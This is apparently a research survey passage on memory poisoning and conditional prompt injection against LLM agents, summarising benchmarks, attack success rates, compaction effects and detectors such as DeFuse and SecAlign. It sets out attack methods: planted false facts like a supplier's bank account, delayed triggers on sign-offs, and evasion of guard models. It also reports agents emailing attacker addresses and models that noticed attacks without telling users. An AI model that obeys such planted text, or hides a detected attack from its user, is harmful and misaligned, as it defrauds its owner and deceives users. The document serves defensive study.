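Attackers design their text to get stored in memory, unlike the claims in AuthMem-Bench, and over time researchers have shown that attacks can succeed with less and less access. AgentPoison (2024) relied on privileged access. Lin and colleagues report that it succeeded more than 80% of the time while poisoning under 0.1% of the agent's records. MINJA (2025) needed only ordinary queries to the agent. By 2026 an attacker could succeed by writing a web page or a document, without ever interacting with the agent.

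Pulipaka and colleagues studied this last kind of attacker. They tried to make an assistant read a document and store a false memory about its user, such as a preference for a brand or a habit of uploading files to a certain address. They paired documents with attack goals to make 700 cases. The goal in 500 of them was to change the assistant's conversation, for instance its recommendations or its picture of the user, and in the other 200 it was to change how an agent used its tools. The researchers used one reusable attack text for all the documents and goals, and counted a success only if the stored memory had the meaning the attacker intended.

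The table gives results for five of the six models, each writing its own notes. For the sixth, DeepSeek V4-Pro, the paper gives two conflicting figures. The write rates are out of 500 and 200 cases. Each end-to-end rate is out of 100 cases and covers later requests on a related subject.

| Model | Written, conversation goals | Written, tool-use goals | End to end, conversation | End to end, tool use |
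|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 58.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 41.0% | 63.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 69.0% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 73.9% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 52.0% | 3.0% |

The near-perfect write rates depend on a well-prepared attack. When a simpler attack hid the false memory in a made-up user review, GPT-5.5 stored 4.2% of the conversation goals and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored none, but Kimi-K2.6 still stored 62.8%.

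When Claude stored nothing, it often told the user that the document contained an instruction it wouldn't follow. In such cases, the other models usually answered the question without mentioning the attack, even when their reasoning showed that they had noticed it.

A separate manager reduced the write rate in most cases. For GPT-5.5 it fell from 99.8% to 75.0% on conversation goals, and for Claude from 64.2% to 13.6%. When Pulipaka and colleagues replayed the same conversations through five different managers, the share of false memories stored depended heavily on the model, ranging from 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. These managers never received the attack text itself, but they stored false memories because the assistant had repeated them in its reply.

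The main experiments used reconstructions of the companies' system prompts, some of them from leaked copies, so the researchers also tried attacks by hand on the real websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts. The attack therefore works on real products, but these results don't establish how often it would succeed in general, because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in their own tests.

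GPT-5.5 still stored 94.6% of the conversation goals when a short instruction told it not to save things based on outside content alone. Putting markers around the document and adding a reminder that it was untrusted cut this to 4.6%, but GPT-5.4 still stored 69.6%. A longer instruction, refined against earlier attacks, held all six models to 6.2% or less. When the researchers adapted the attack to that defence, Kimi-K2.6 went back up to 64.6%. Like the source-aware writers in AuthMem-Bench, these models can often separate a document from its reader when the prompt points out the difference, but an attacker can adapt the attack to get around the prompt.

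### Conditional rates and end-to-end rates

In the best-known result from Pulipaka and colleagues, agents that retrieved a planted memory took the attacker's intended action in 60–89% of tests. The abstract correctly reports this rate "among successful retrievals", but the introduction mistakenly gives it as the retrieval rate, which the body of the paper reports as 94–98% for related tasks. The 60–89% range covers only tool-use goals and tasks related to the planted memory. On unrelated tasks, the range was 6–17%.

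To get an end-to-end rate, one has to multiply the stages:

$$\text{end to end} = \text{written} \times \text{retrieved, if written} \times \text{used, if retrieved}$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and conversation goals, the three figures were 72.0%, 87.5% and 82.5%, which multiply to 52.0%. The 72.0% differs from the 64.2% in the table because it comes from the 100 cases in this part of the study. For tool-use goals, Claude wrote only 3 of 100 false memories, but it retrieved and used all three, so the end-to-end rate is 3.0%.

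Claude's 60% in the conditional test is therefore compatible with a very low overall risk from this attack. Pulipaka and colleagues could measure it only because they placed memories in the store themselves, including ones that Claude would not write. Three or even fifteen memories would have been too few to study. But the conditional rate measures only what happens if a bad memory gets in by some route. Across the five models, end-to-end success on related requests was 41.0–73.9% for conversation goals and 3.0–66.0% for tool use. Those ranges, like the end-to-end columns in the table, come from a set-up in which a separate model picks the memories relevant to each request. Success on unrelated requests never exceeded 5.0% there, but it reached 11.0% when every memory was in the context and an estimated 27.5% when the system retrieved memories by similarity of meaning.

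Dash and colleagues tested two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, on MPBench, their benchmark of 3,240 attack cases. Both agents used the model GPT-OSS-120B. The average attack success rate was 50.46% (34.25% for OpenClaw and 66.67% for HERMES), but this measures only how often the agent wrote the attacker's content to memory. On average, 41.05% of the written memories influenced a later session.

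Dash and colleagues don't report an end-to-end rate, but multiplying the two figures for each type of attack and averaging the results gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. This gap is far wider than the gap in write rates. HERMES saves more readily, and it also loads its memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw has to search for it. The experiment used only one model, so it is hard to say how well these numbers would apply to others.

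### Why defences built for single sessions miss these writes

MPBench has six classes of attack. Two use commands to save something, and one of these takes effect only after the user gives an ordinary reply such as "yes". A third repeats a claim until a summariser treats it as important. The remaining three contain no command. One presents a false fact as ordinary knowledge, another supplies a made-up record of a past success for the agent to imitate, and the last leads the agent through a task with one bad step, which the agent then writes into a skill.

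The supplier example is a false fact. OpenClaw stored 8.33% of these and HERMES stored 64.50%, so whether the writing policy is cautious or generous matters a great deal for false facts. Only HERMES can turn its own experience into skills, and it wrote the attacker's step into a skill in 58.33% of cases. Dash and colleagues add that HERMES revises its skills as it uses them and treats any step that runs without an error as sound. A bad step that runs without an error would then survive each revision, and later steps might come to depend on it.

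Of the four prompt injection detectors also tested, PromptArmor did best, flagging 67.67% of the attacks overall and raising false alarms on only 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84.44% of the attacks with recognisable patterns, such as commands or heavy repetition, but only 42.50% of those that looked like legitimate content. Retraining on memory attacks didn't solve this. One detector, PIGuard, became almost equally good at catching both kinds, but it caught fewer than half of either.

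A detector of this sort examines a text only when it arrives, and Lin and colleagues note that a check confined to one session can't observe both the planting and the later action. In the supplier case, the summary and the later payment request would each look harmless, and the document is gone by the time of the payment. A check made when the note is about to be written to memory would have more information, since it could compare the proposed note with the message the claim came from.

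## How stored text returns in later sessions

After the assistant saves the supplier's bank details, how likely they are to reach the model in a later session depends largely on where it saved them.

### Three routes back into the context

Text that the harness loads in every session, such as Codex's AGENTS.md files, takes part of the context window each time. Developers therefore have a reason to keep it short, and most stored text has to return some other way.

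A common way is a similarity search, which compares the list of numbers for the owner's request, its embedding $E(q)$, with the embedding $E(m)$ of each stored note. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q,m) = \frac{E(q)\cdot E(m)}{\|E(q)\|\,\|E(m)\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides out the lengths of the two vectors these lists represent, so the score depends only on their directions. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when the texts are mostly unrelated. The system then puts the $K$ highest-scoring notes into the context.

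The formula's score does not depend on who wrote a note or whether it is true. The attacker's note scores well against a request to pay the supplier because it is on the same subject. The owner's note of the old account would probably score about as well, and the model might then receive both.

Text can also return when the model opens something during a task, such as a project file or an old support ticket. In many agents, similarity search also runs only when the model calls a search tool.

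Xie and colleagues used XSPI-Bench, a set of 486 cases, to measure how much the route matters. They built an agent with a memory, a file workspace and 14 tools, gave it work in e-commerce, travel and finance, and ran each case three times with each of five models. In the first session, the agent received the attacker's request and could write to persistent storage. The researchers then ended the session, discarded the conversation and started a new session with an ordinary request from the victim.

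Text in always-loaded storage reached the later context every time. Text that depended on retrieval did so only about half the time, and in 79.4% of incorporation failures the agent had never run a search. The same planted sentence is therefore about twice as likely to reach the model from a start-up file as from a searchable store. A developer may choose the start-up file because the agent kept missing the information elsewhere, without meaning to give the text more influence.

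### What a single success rate hides

Across all five models, 41.9% of attempts on XSPI-Bench achieved the attacker's goal, and the average in each of the three domains was between 40.0% and 45.0%. As before, each end-to-end rate is the product of the rates for the separate stages.

Two models in the e-commerce domain have fairly similar totals but very different stages.

| Model | Written | Incorporated, if written | Activated, if incorporated | End to end |
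|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 37.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 74.4% | 39.6% | 28.4% |

For GLM-5.1, 0.370 × 0.933 × 1.000 gives about 34.5%, which matches the reported total apart from rounding. For Llama, 0.963 × 0.744 × 0.396 gives 28.4%.

In about 68 of every 100 attempts, the Llama agent stored the planted text and the attack then failed, but the text remained in storage. The same happened in about 2 of every 100 attempts with GLM. The totals alone, which make Llama look slightly safer, don't show this difference.

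A different model might later act on the stored text. Suppose an operator replaces Llama with GLM and keeps the old memory. Multiplying Llama's write rate by GLM's rates for the later stages gives 0.963 × 0.933 × 1.000, or about 90%, far above the total for either model. This estimate is probably too high, because GLM's later rates come only from text that GLM itself had stored. In e-commerce, attacks on GLM succeeded with 81.5% of false facts, 22.2% of actions and none of the preferences, so GLM probably stored mostly facts, which are the easiest to activate. Even so, an operator who checked only each model's total would miss the risk of combining them.

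The stages also fail for different reasons. Explicit refusals made up 71.3% of the write failures. In 52.7% of the activation failures, the agent had the planted text in its context but kept to its existing decision criteria.

That may explain why attacks' success depended so much on the attacker's goal. Across all models and domains, attacks succeeded 73.6% of the time when they planted a false fact, 35.5% when they tried to change an action and 6.8% when they tried to change a preference. A false fact can fill a gap without contradicting anything, whereas a planted preference has to displace the standards the agent already applies. Pulipaka and colleagues succeeded much more often with planted preferences, but they presented them as facts about the user. The supplier's bank details are also a false fact, so the owner is exposed to the kind of attack that worked best.

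Xie and colleagues also tried four guard models, small models that classify text as safe or hostile. The guards detected between 0% and 14.8% of cases at injection. At activation, they detected between 0.4% and 36.2% of the cases in which the text had already been stored and loaded. PIGuard performed best at both points. Checking the text a second time evidently helps little if the detector can't recognise it as hostile.

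A larger detector can do better, at least when the text contains a command. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) planted a fake compliance memo telling an agent to forward outgoing email to an outside address. A judge with 7 billion parameters missed the memo in all 120 of its decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged it in 50 of 50 trials and raised no false alarms on ordinary compliance documents. But all 50 trials used the same memo, and its instruction to forward email to an outside address is obviously suspicious.

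### Why summarising may not remove planted text

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested in *Zombie Agents* whether planted commands survive as agents shorten and rewrite what they store. They ran the test on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash.

Some of their agents had a sliding-window memory, which drops the oldest text to make room for new text. Ordinary injections disappeared once the window filled. The researchers' own attack stayed in the window because the planted command sent the agent back to the attacker's page during each new task, and every visit added a fresh copy.

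Other agents searched a database of 3,000 entries. The attack put about 240 copies into it, less than a tenth of the total, written to match many different subjects. On unrelated tasks, about 23 of the 50 retrieved entries came from the attacker. This followed 300 rounds of tasks designed to lead the agent to the attacker's page, far more exposure than the supplier gets from one document.

Rewriting the history reduced the attack's success rate from about 77% when agents kept it raw to about 12% when they wrote reflections on it, and to between 3% and 15% when they distilled it into reusable experience. Yang, He and colleagues don't consider this a defence, since any planted command that survives may become a permanent rule. The commands were also long and unrelated to the task, so a model extracting lessons was likely to drop them.

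Context compaction is instead meant to let the agent continue its work. Under the Codex compaction instruction, reproduced in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), the summary should include constraints, user preferences and any critical data needed to continue. An account number for an upcoming payment is that kind of data. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveys 29 compaction prompts and finds that under most of them the summary should include decisions and next steps. It adds that after compaction an agent can't distinguish a plan the summariser made up from a fact the agent learned from its environment.

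Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker's details survive compaction in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*. Of 1,472 test summaries made with various models and prompts, 918 omitted the attacker's identifier, such as an account number or email address. Newer models omitted it less often. In live sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 19 of 20 summaries kept the account number from an injected instruction, but recorded that the agent had declined the instruction. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 marked the identifier as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it.

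The marks mostly disappeared when the attacker wrote plain data instead of a command. In one Claude Code test, a landlord's notice listed the attacker's account as the one for rent. Every summary that kept the number stated it plainly as the notice's rent account. The supplier case is essentially the same. A better summariser flags more commands, but it also preserves details better, and it has no obvious reason to flag this account number.

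Lengthening the session didn't help either. When Fei and colleagues added harmless tool calls before or after the poisoned item, summaries made under Claude Code's default prompt kept the account about as often as without the extra calls, or more often.

Repeated rewriting made little difference to whether a planted claim survived. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) planted a false claim in a conversation and compacted it five times in a row, using the summarising prompts of three coding agents and 18 chains of summaries for each. After the first round, the claim was present in 72% of chains with pi's prompt, 94% with Gemini CLI's and 89% with Codex's. The wording of the summaries changed each time, but the chains that kept the claim in the first round still had it after the fifth, and all three figures were the same. The summaries also roughly doubled in length over the five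 rounds, so there was little need to cut anything, and a strict length limit might have given a different result.

### How planted text builds up over many sessions

A working assistant also stores new text after every task, which could bury a planted note or produce more notes that agree with it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed both effects through 155 task sequences in which an agent handled office work, travel, banking and Slack messages. The researchers added the attacker's text to a single tool result, usually in the first session, then let the agent continue without further interference.

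The table covers 93 sequences, each within one kind of work, run on GPT-5.6 Luna with an attack that the researchers hadn't tuned. The first and last columns are shares of the 93 sequences, and the middle two are shares of all later tasks, about 700 in total.

| Memory system | Planted text stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on in later tasks | Runs with at least one later success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
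| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |

Four of the five systems stored the text almost every time, so most of the difference between them arose after storage. This is clearest in Graphiti, which stores a full record of each session but whose search returns short statements about how things are related. In one banking run, the record contained the attacker's text word for word, but the returned statements omitted it. Mem0 did more of its filtering before storage and often didn't save the planted text.

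The attack on Letta succeeded in only 16.7% of runs and 15.3% of all later tasks. These rates are close, which suggests that once the attack succeeded in a run, it affected most of the later tasks in that run. Letta's small core memory, which is always in the context, would produce this pattern. In longer sequences of up to 60 sessions that mixed the four kinds of work, attacks on the other four systems became less frequent over time, but attacks on Letta still occurred in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions after the injection.

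Planted text also produced new copies of itself. When an agent retrieves the text and acts on it, the memory system writes up the session, and that write-up may contain the attacker's instruction or an account of the agent following it. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues excluded retrieved memories from the material used for these write-ups, so copies could come only from what the agent said or did or from what its tools returned. Even so, 18% to 40% of retrievals containing planted text included at least one newer copy, depending on the memory system. After the researchers tuned the attack to each system, the range was 37% to 63%.

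In the supplier case, the first payment to the attacker would create a record of the firm paying this supplier at the new account. The next time the assistant looked for confirmation, it could find both the original note and a past payment that matched it. Deleting the note would not remove the payment record.

A memory that already holds many conversations gives some protection. In another set of 124 runs, the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations. Four of the five systems still stored the planted text more than 95% of the time, but all five retrieved it less often than without the earlier conversations. Letta retrieved it in 7.9% of later tasks, down from 55.7%, and no attack on Letta succeeded. The existing memories may have influenced what Letta promoted to its core memory, which is always loaded. Planting text in such a store can therefore be difficult,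 but any text that gets in is still dangerous.

With Memora, the agent acted on the planted text in only 5.3% of later tasks, but it did so at least once in 45.2% of runs. The second figure matters most to an attacker who wants a single large payment.

### The gap between storing an instruction and acting on it

A model can have planted text in its context without acting on it. To study this, Leong recorded separately whether an agent called its save tool, whether the saved text named the attacker's address, and whether the agent later sent email to that address. He tested 29 model versions from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all with simulated tools.

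Each run had four sessions. In the first, the user asked the agent to find compliance rules in the company's documents and save them, and the agent found the fake memo. Two ordinary sessions followed. In the fourth, the user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a status email. The first session made storage easy, because the user asked for it and the agent had only three documents to search. The results are therefore better evidence of what agents do with a stored instruction than of how often they would save one unprompted.

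Seven of the 29 versions sent email to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and another eleven did so in some runs. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent nothing to the attacker in 40 runs each, but the attacker's address was in memory in 40, 33 and 31 of those runs, respectively.

But the user had asked only for a draft, and these three models had sent almost no email to anyone. Leong then changed the last request to include some project news and ask the agent to both draft and send the email.

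| Model | Sent to the attacker when asked to draft | Sent to the attacker when asked to send |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |

The original zeros showed only that the task gave the agents little occasion to send anything. Leong added this test after seeing the first results. It gave the agents both news to report and permission to send, so it can't separate the effects of the two changes. It is still good evidence that a model isn't necessarily resistant just because a stored instruction stayed dormant in one task.

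The wording of the stored note seems to explain much of the difference between runs. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Haiku, 11 of the 17 runs with a plain forwarding rule in memory ended with email going to the attacker. In the other 23 runs, the note asked for verification, contained a warning or didn't mention the address, and no email went to the attacker. The models wrote these notes themselves, so this is a correlation, but it fits the evidence that a claim's wording in memory affects what an agent does with it. Most of Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models stored either nothing or a warning. With the original request to draft, no Anthropic model sent email to the attacker in more than one run in ten.

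Dabirsiaghi found a similar gap after compaction. A forged approval to run a command was in the summary at every conversation length tested, but the agent acted on it in 5 of 5 runs at about 26,000 tokens and in 2 of 5 at about 263,000. A genuine approval from the user had the same effect as the forged one at each of these lengths. The agent was apparently more cautious about the command when the summary contained a lot of other material, and it didn't detect the forgery. With five runs per condition, the size of the drop is very uncertain.

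A fault in the read path can also make an agent look safe. An earlier version of Leong's study found much less harmful action because a bug in the memory tool discarded the attacker's rule and kept only its label. GPT-5.1 sent email to the attacker in 10 of 10 runs with the bug fixed, and in none when the bug was put back the same day. Leong could not have determined from the end-to-end rate alone whether the model was rejecting the rule or never receiving it.

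Leong also tried removing the tool that reads stored values, which stopped the attack completely in eight of nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). Other models still reached the same text by another route. Without the tool, GPT-5.1 emailed the attacker in 74 of 99 runs, each time after searching the company's documents again and finding the original memo. When Leong removed the document search too, the attack failed in all 285 runs. Some of these runs predate the bug fix, so the exact rates are doubtful, but the tool logs show which route the text took. In the supplier case, deleting the assistant's note would not be enough if the document was still in the inbox, because the assistant could read the document again when searching for the supplier's bank details.

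## Why models carry out instructions that wait for a condition

Many planted instructions tell an agent to do something when a later event happens. Suppose the supplier's document had told the assistant to forward the firm's invoices to an outside address the next time the owner approved a payment. The attack would work only if the model noticed the approval and followed the stranger's rule. Some models do this fairly often, and one likely reason is that people want them to follow rules of this form.

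### Acting on a later cue is a useful ability

Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to share slides once they are approved. The agent should keep waiting during a later discussion about revisions, even though it is related to the request. When an approval notice arrives, the agent should share the slides without anyone repeating the request, and only once. Psychologists call this ability prospective memory, which means remembering to do something at the right moment in the future.

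*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on earlier information when it becomes relevant, using 1,265 tasks, some built on if-then rules. In a typical case, a user mentions a cello in the trunk of a taxi and, after some unrelated conversation, reports having arrived. The model should then remind the user about the cello. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 gave the reminder in 98.2% of the plain cases. But when the user had already dealt with the problem, it correctly said nothing only 43.9% of the time. When conversations grew to about 40,000 tokens, GPT-5.2's rate in the plain cases fell to 92.6%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 73.4% to 51.2%.

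Models are also more likely to miss these instructions when they have other work to do. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) tested three models on more than 8,000 prompts with formatting instructions, such as a phrase to put at the end of the reply. Compliance dropped by 2–21% when the models also had to solve another task, and it dropped most for instructions about the ending. In TriggerBench, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 73.4% to 36.7% when the message with the cue also contained an unrelated request.

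Developers therefore have good reason to make models better at retaining delayed instructions. Planted instructions would presumably work more often too, unless the models also learn to consider who gave an instruction.

### The model judges the condition itself

A conventional job scheduler lists each job with its start time and the account that created it, and a separate program starts the jobs. An ordinary agent has nothing like this for a rule it reads in a document. The rule is just text in the context, and if the newest message matches the condition, the model may produce the tool call that the rule describes.

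The condition can therefore be as loose as one a person would give a colleague, such as the end of a conversation. For the same reason, the rule can't trigger itself. A rule for five o'clock has no effect unless something calls the model at that time and the model can get the time from its context or a tool.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that only role markers separate a tool's output from the user's requests. When a rule's condition comes true, no component outside the model checks those markers to see who set the rule. The model has to give the rule the right weight itself, perhaps many messages after the rule was set.

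Some researchers have moved part of this job into ordinary code. Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, keep delayed tasks in a separate store, where each record has the form

$$I = (\varphi, \alpha, \sigma)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the condition, $\alpha$ is the action, and $\sigma$ is the status (pending, done or cancelled). Fixed rules check conditions that depend on the clock, and a model judges conditions that depend on events. On PM-Bench, a simulated week of delayed tasks, the store raised DeepSeek-Chat's score from 67.7 to 82.9 out of 100. The score penalises missed and unwanted actions.

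The record has no field for the person who set the rule. If the agent's input included the supplier's document, the step that extracts tasks from text could create a pending task from it, and its record would look just like one for a task the owner set.

Bei and colleagues come closer to recording provenance, because their system links every pending task to the observations that support it. When they replaced the linked observations with the most recent ones, Claude Haiku 4.5's false-alarm rate more than doubled. Knowing where a task came from evidently helps an agent time its actions, apart from any effect on security. But the code checks only that the references are valid, and a model still judges whether the evidence justifies acting. Neither system separately checks whether whoever set a rule was entitled to do so.

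### The gap between the check and the action

In a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, a program checks something and uses it later, after the check has stopped being valid. Typically, an attacker swaps a file between the two steps. With a planted rule, the text stays the same but the circumstances change between the check and the use.

While the assistant summarises the document, the condition in the rule about forwarding invoices is false, so a model that follows the rule behaves the same as one that ignores it, and the owner gets a normal summary. A filter trained on commands to do something immediately may not recognise the rule as an attack. Later the owner approves a payment, and a filter that examines the approval finds a genuine message from the right person.

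The rule calls for no action until the approval. Unless something inspects the outgoing email, only the model's own judgement can stop it.

### The same instruction with and without a condition

Szczepaniak and colleagues measured how much difference the condition makes. They wrote 896 pairs of instructions and planted them in emails, web pages, bank transactions and similar material. Each pair shared a harmful goal and appeared in the same document, but one instruction called for the action immediately and the other made it depend on something the user would say later.

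Each test had two turns. In the first, the user made an ordinary request that led the agent to read the document. In the second, the user sent a harmless message that matched the condition. The agents worked in AgentDojo, a test environment with banking, travel, Slack and office tools. An attack counted as successful only if the agent made the harmful tool call and the environment carried it out.

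The table shows the share of the 896 cases in which the attack succeeded. The last two columns split the conditional successes by turn, and a few runs appear in both.

| Model | Immediate | Conditional | Conditional, first turn | Conditional, trigger turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 0.3% | 33.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.1% | 26.1% | 0.0% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.0% | 19.4% | 2.6% | 17.1% |
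| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 18.6% | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 13.1% | 0.2% | 12.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Mean | 2.4% | 16.5% | | |

The conditional version's higher success rate is not explained by its having a second chance. The immediate version was also in the conversation during the second turn, when the user sent the same message, and no model acted on it then. On most models, conditional attacks succeeded almost entirely at the trigger turn. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which often acted on the conditional instruction as soon as it received it. Only 45% of the successful conditional attacks on it came from runs in which it had waited. That model also accounts for about four fifths of the immediate version's average success rate.

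A model's response to immediate instructions was a poor predictor of its response to conditional ones. Four models followed none of the immediate instructions, but they followed the conditional version at rates from 2.1% to 34.2%. Szczepaniak and colleagues conclude that the danger is greatest for capable, well-aligned models, which a developer would expect to be safe. The Qwen results don't fit that conclusion well, since the 72-billion-parameter model resisted both versions. Both Qwen models often identified the planted text as phishing. Most of the seven models are also old, and Grok-4.20 ran without reasoning, so the study provides little evidence about the strongest current models.

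The experiment can't show why the condition helps. When a model ignores an immediate command, the conversation then contains an example of it doing something else, and it may continue that way. A conditional instruction creates no such example before its condition is met. It also adds an action to what the user wants, whereas an immediate command often competes with the user's request.

Some conditions worked much better than others. With Grok-4.20, 59.6% of attacks succeeded when the condition was a sign-off such as "thanks" or "bye", compared with 19.3% when it was a request for some kind of task and 2.3% when it referred to the conversation itself. The order was the same for the other four susceptible models. Szczepaniak and colleagues emphasise that users pay little attention when signing off, which would help an attacker in practice. But the messages in the experiment came from a script,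 so users' inattention can't explain why the models acted. A sign-off leaves the model with no other task, which would fit the evidence that competing work causes models to miss delayed instructions.

The harmful goals included financial fraud, such as sending money or changing a scheduled payment. In about 100 cases per model, conditional instructions of this kind succeeded 36% of the time with Grok-4.20, 42% with Llama-3.1-70B and 25% with GPT-4.1.

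### Why hardening a model against injection leaves a gap

A developer can also train a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of responses, rewarding the one in each pair that ignores the planted instruction. Szczepaniak and colleagues tested a released version based on Llama 3.3 70B, using 2,002 pairs.

| Model | Immediate | Conditional, first turn | Conditional, trigger turn | Conditional, either turn |
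|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7% | 12.0% | 17.1% | 27.5% |
| With SecAlign | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.8% | 11.8% |

The training stopped every attack on the first turn, but the model still followed 11.8% of the conditional instructions, always at the trigger turn. Szczepaniak and colleagues attribute this to the training examples, which put the hostile text and the response to it in a single turn. At the trigger turn, the newest text is a genuine user message, and the planted instruction is already in the conversation history. The model had learned to ignore instructions in newly arrived data, but did not reliably ignore planted instructions from earlier turns.

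They then trained the model further on 1,200 examples of the two-turn pattern. The best version still acted on 9.6% of the conditional instructions, and more training made it slightly worse. This was a short run, so a larger one might do better. Training models to rank instructions by their source might also help.

The unprotected Llama 3.3 70B followed 18.7% of the immediate instructions, whereas Llama-3.1-70B followed 0.1% in the earlier test. The tests used different models and partly different set-ups, and adding a condition gave a much smaller advantage with Llama 3.3 70B. The conditional version did better in both tests, but the roughly sevenfold difference between the averages of 16.5% and 2.4% shouldn't be taken as a general rule.

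### Trials on nine products

Rehberger had shown a delayed trigger working in Google's Gemini in 2024. Szczepaniak and colleagues tried their attacks on nine products, eight of them coding agents. They planted text in the introductory file of a code repository and asked the agent to download the repository and read it. They then sent a harmless follow-up message containing the trigger. They counted an attack on a coding agent as successful if data they had planted reached a server they controlled.

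Across the nine products, the conditional version's success rate ranged from 43% of trials on OpenAI's Codex to 83% on Google's Gemini CLI. The immediate version succeeded in 3% of trials on Gemini CLI and never on the other eight products.

Each rate comes from only 30 trials. The 95% confidence interval for Codex runs from 27% to 61%, and the same method gives roughly 66% to 93% for Gemini CLI, so the order of the products in between means very little. Several products also ran on small, cheap models: Codex used a mini version of GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort, Gemini CLI used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and Claude Code used Claude Haiku 4.5. Stronger models might give quite different results. Szczepaniak and colleagues call the trials evidence of feasibility and acknowledge that a better immediate attack could narrow the gap.

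The trials show that these products' safeguards, whatever they were, didn't reliably stop the agent from following a conditional instruction it had already read.

### Finding the condition before it comes true

If a system can't rely on the model at the trigger turn, it can try to remove the instruction when the document arrives. DeFuse, the detector that Szczepaniak and colleagues built for this, looks for the form of a conditional instruction. It moves a 15-word window through the document five words at a time, scores each position, and takes the highest score as the document's score. Scanning a typical document takes about a millisecond.

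Without a detector, 34.3% of the conditional attacks on Llama 3.3 70B succeeded. With DeFuse set to allow false alarms on 5% of harmless texts, 3.0% succeeded. The 34.3% figure is higher than the 27.5% above because it leaves out runs that exceeded the model's context limit.

The researchers calculated this from logs of unprotected runs, counting an attack as blocked if DeFuse flagged anything the agent had read. They didn't measure how much useful work the false alarms would interrupt. At the 5% rate, an agent that read 20 harmless texts would have about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

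DeFuse did badly at a stricter setting, where 25.8% of attacks succeeded. The target was false alarms on 1% of harmless texts, but so many of these texts scored close to the maximum that the nearest usable threshold allowed only 0.1%. Two existing detectors did much better at the 1% target after retraining on conditional attacks. The success rate was 7.5% against Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and 8.1% against PIGuard. Before retraining, 31.7% of attacks had succeeded against PIGuard, barely fewer than with no detector. Most of the improvement evidently came from the new training examples, which any detector can use.

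Long documents are a further problem. If each window has a probability $p$ of causing a false alarm, and the windows are independent, the probability for a document with $N$ windows is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p = 0.01$ and the 402 windows of a 2,000-word document, this is about 98%. When the researchers set the threshold on ordinary emails and then applied it to other texts at full length, DeFuse flagged 46.0% of harmless Wikipedia articles and 83.9% of government reports. They recommend adjusting the threshold to the document's length.

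DeFuse's developers say they haven't tested it against an attacker who rewords the condition to avoid detection. In a milder test, which used wording that wasn't in its training data, DeFuse caught 88.0% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4.7% of harmless texts. Honest documents also contain conditional instructions, such as a contract clause on what the customer should do if a delivery is late. The form of an instruction alone doesn't show whether its author had the right to give it.

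### Rules kept in history, memory and skills

All of these tests had two turns in a single conversation. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared rules and facts stored in different places. The study tested seven models on its benchmark, Sleeper Attack, which has 1,896 cases, and used another model to simulate the tools. The agent read the attacker's text in a tool's output during one request, and the attack had to succeed during a later one. The text could persist in the conversation history, in memory or in a skill. For comparison, the study included a direct version in which the attack had to succeed within the first request.

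In some cases, the planted instruction lacked a detail the attacker didn't know, so the agent first had to get it from the user. The table gives average success rates across the seven models.

| What the attacker planted | Direct | History | Memory | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| An instruction with a missing detail | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
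| A false fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

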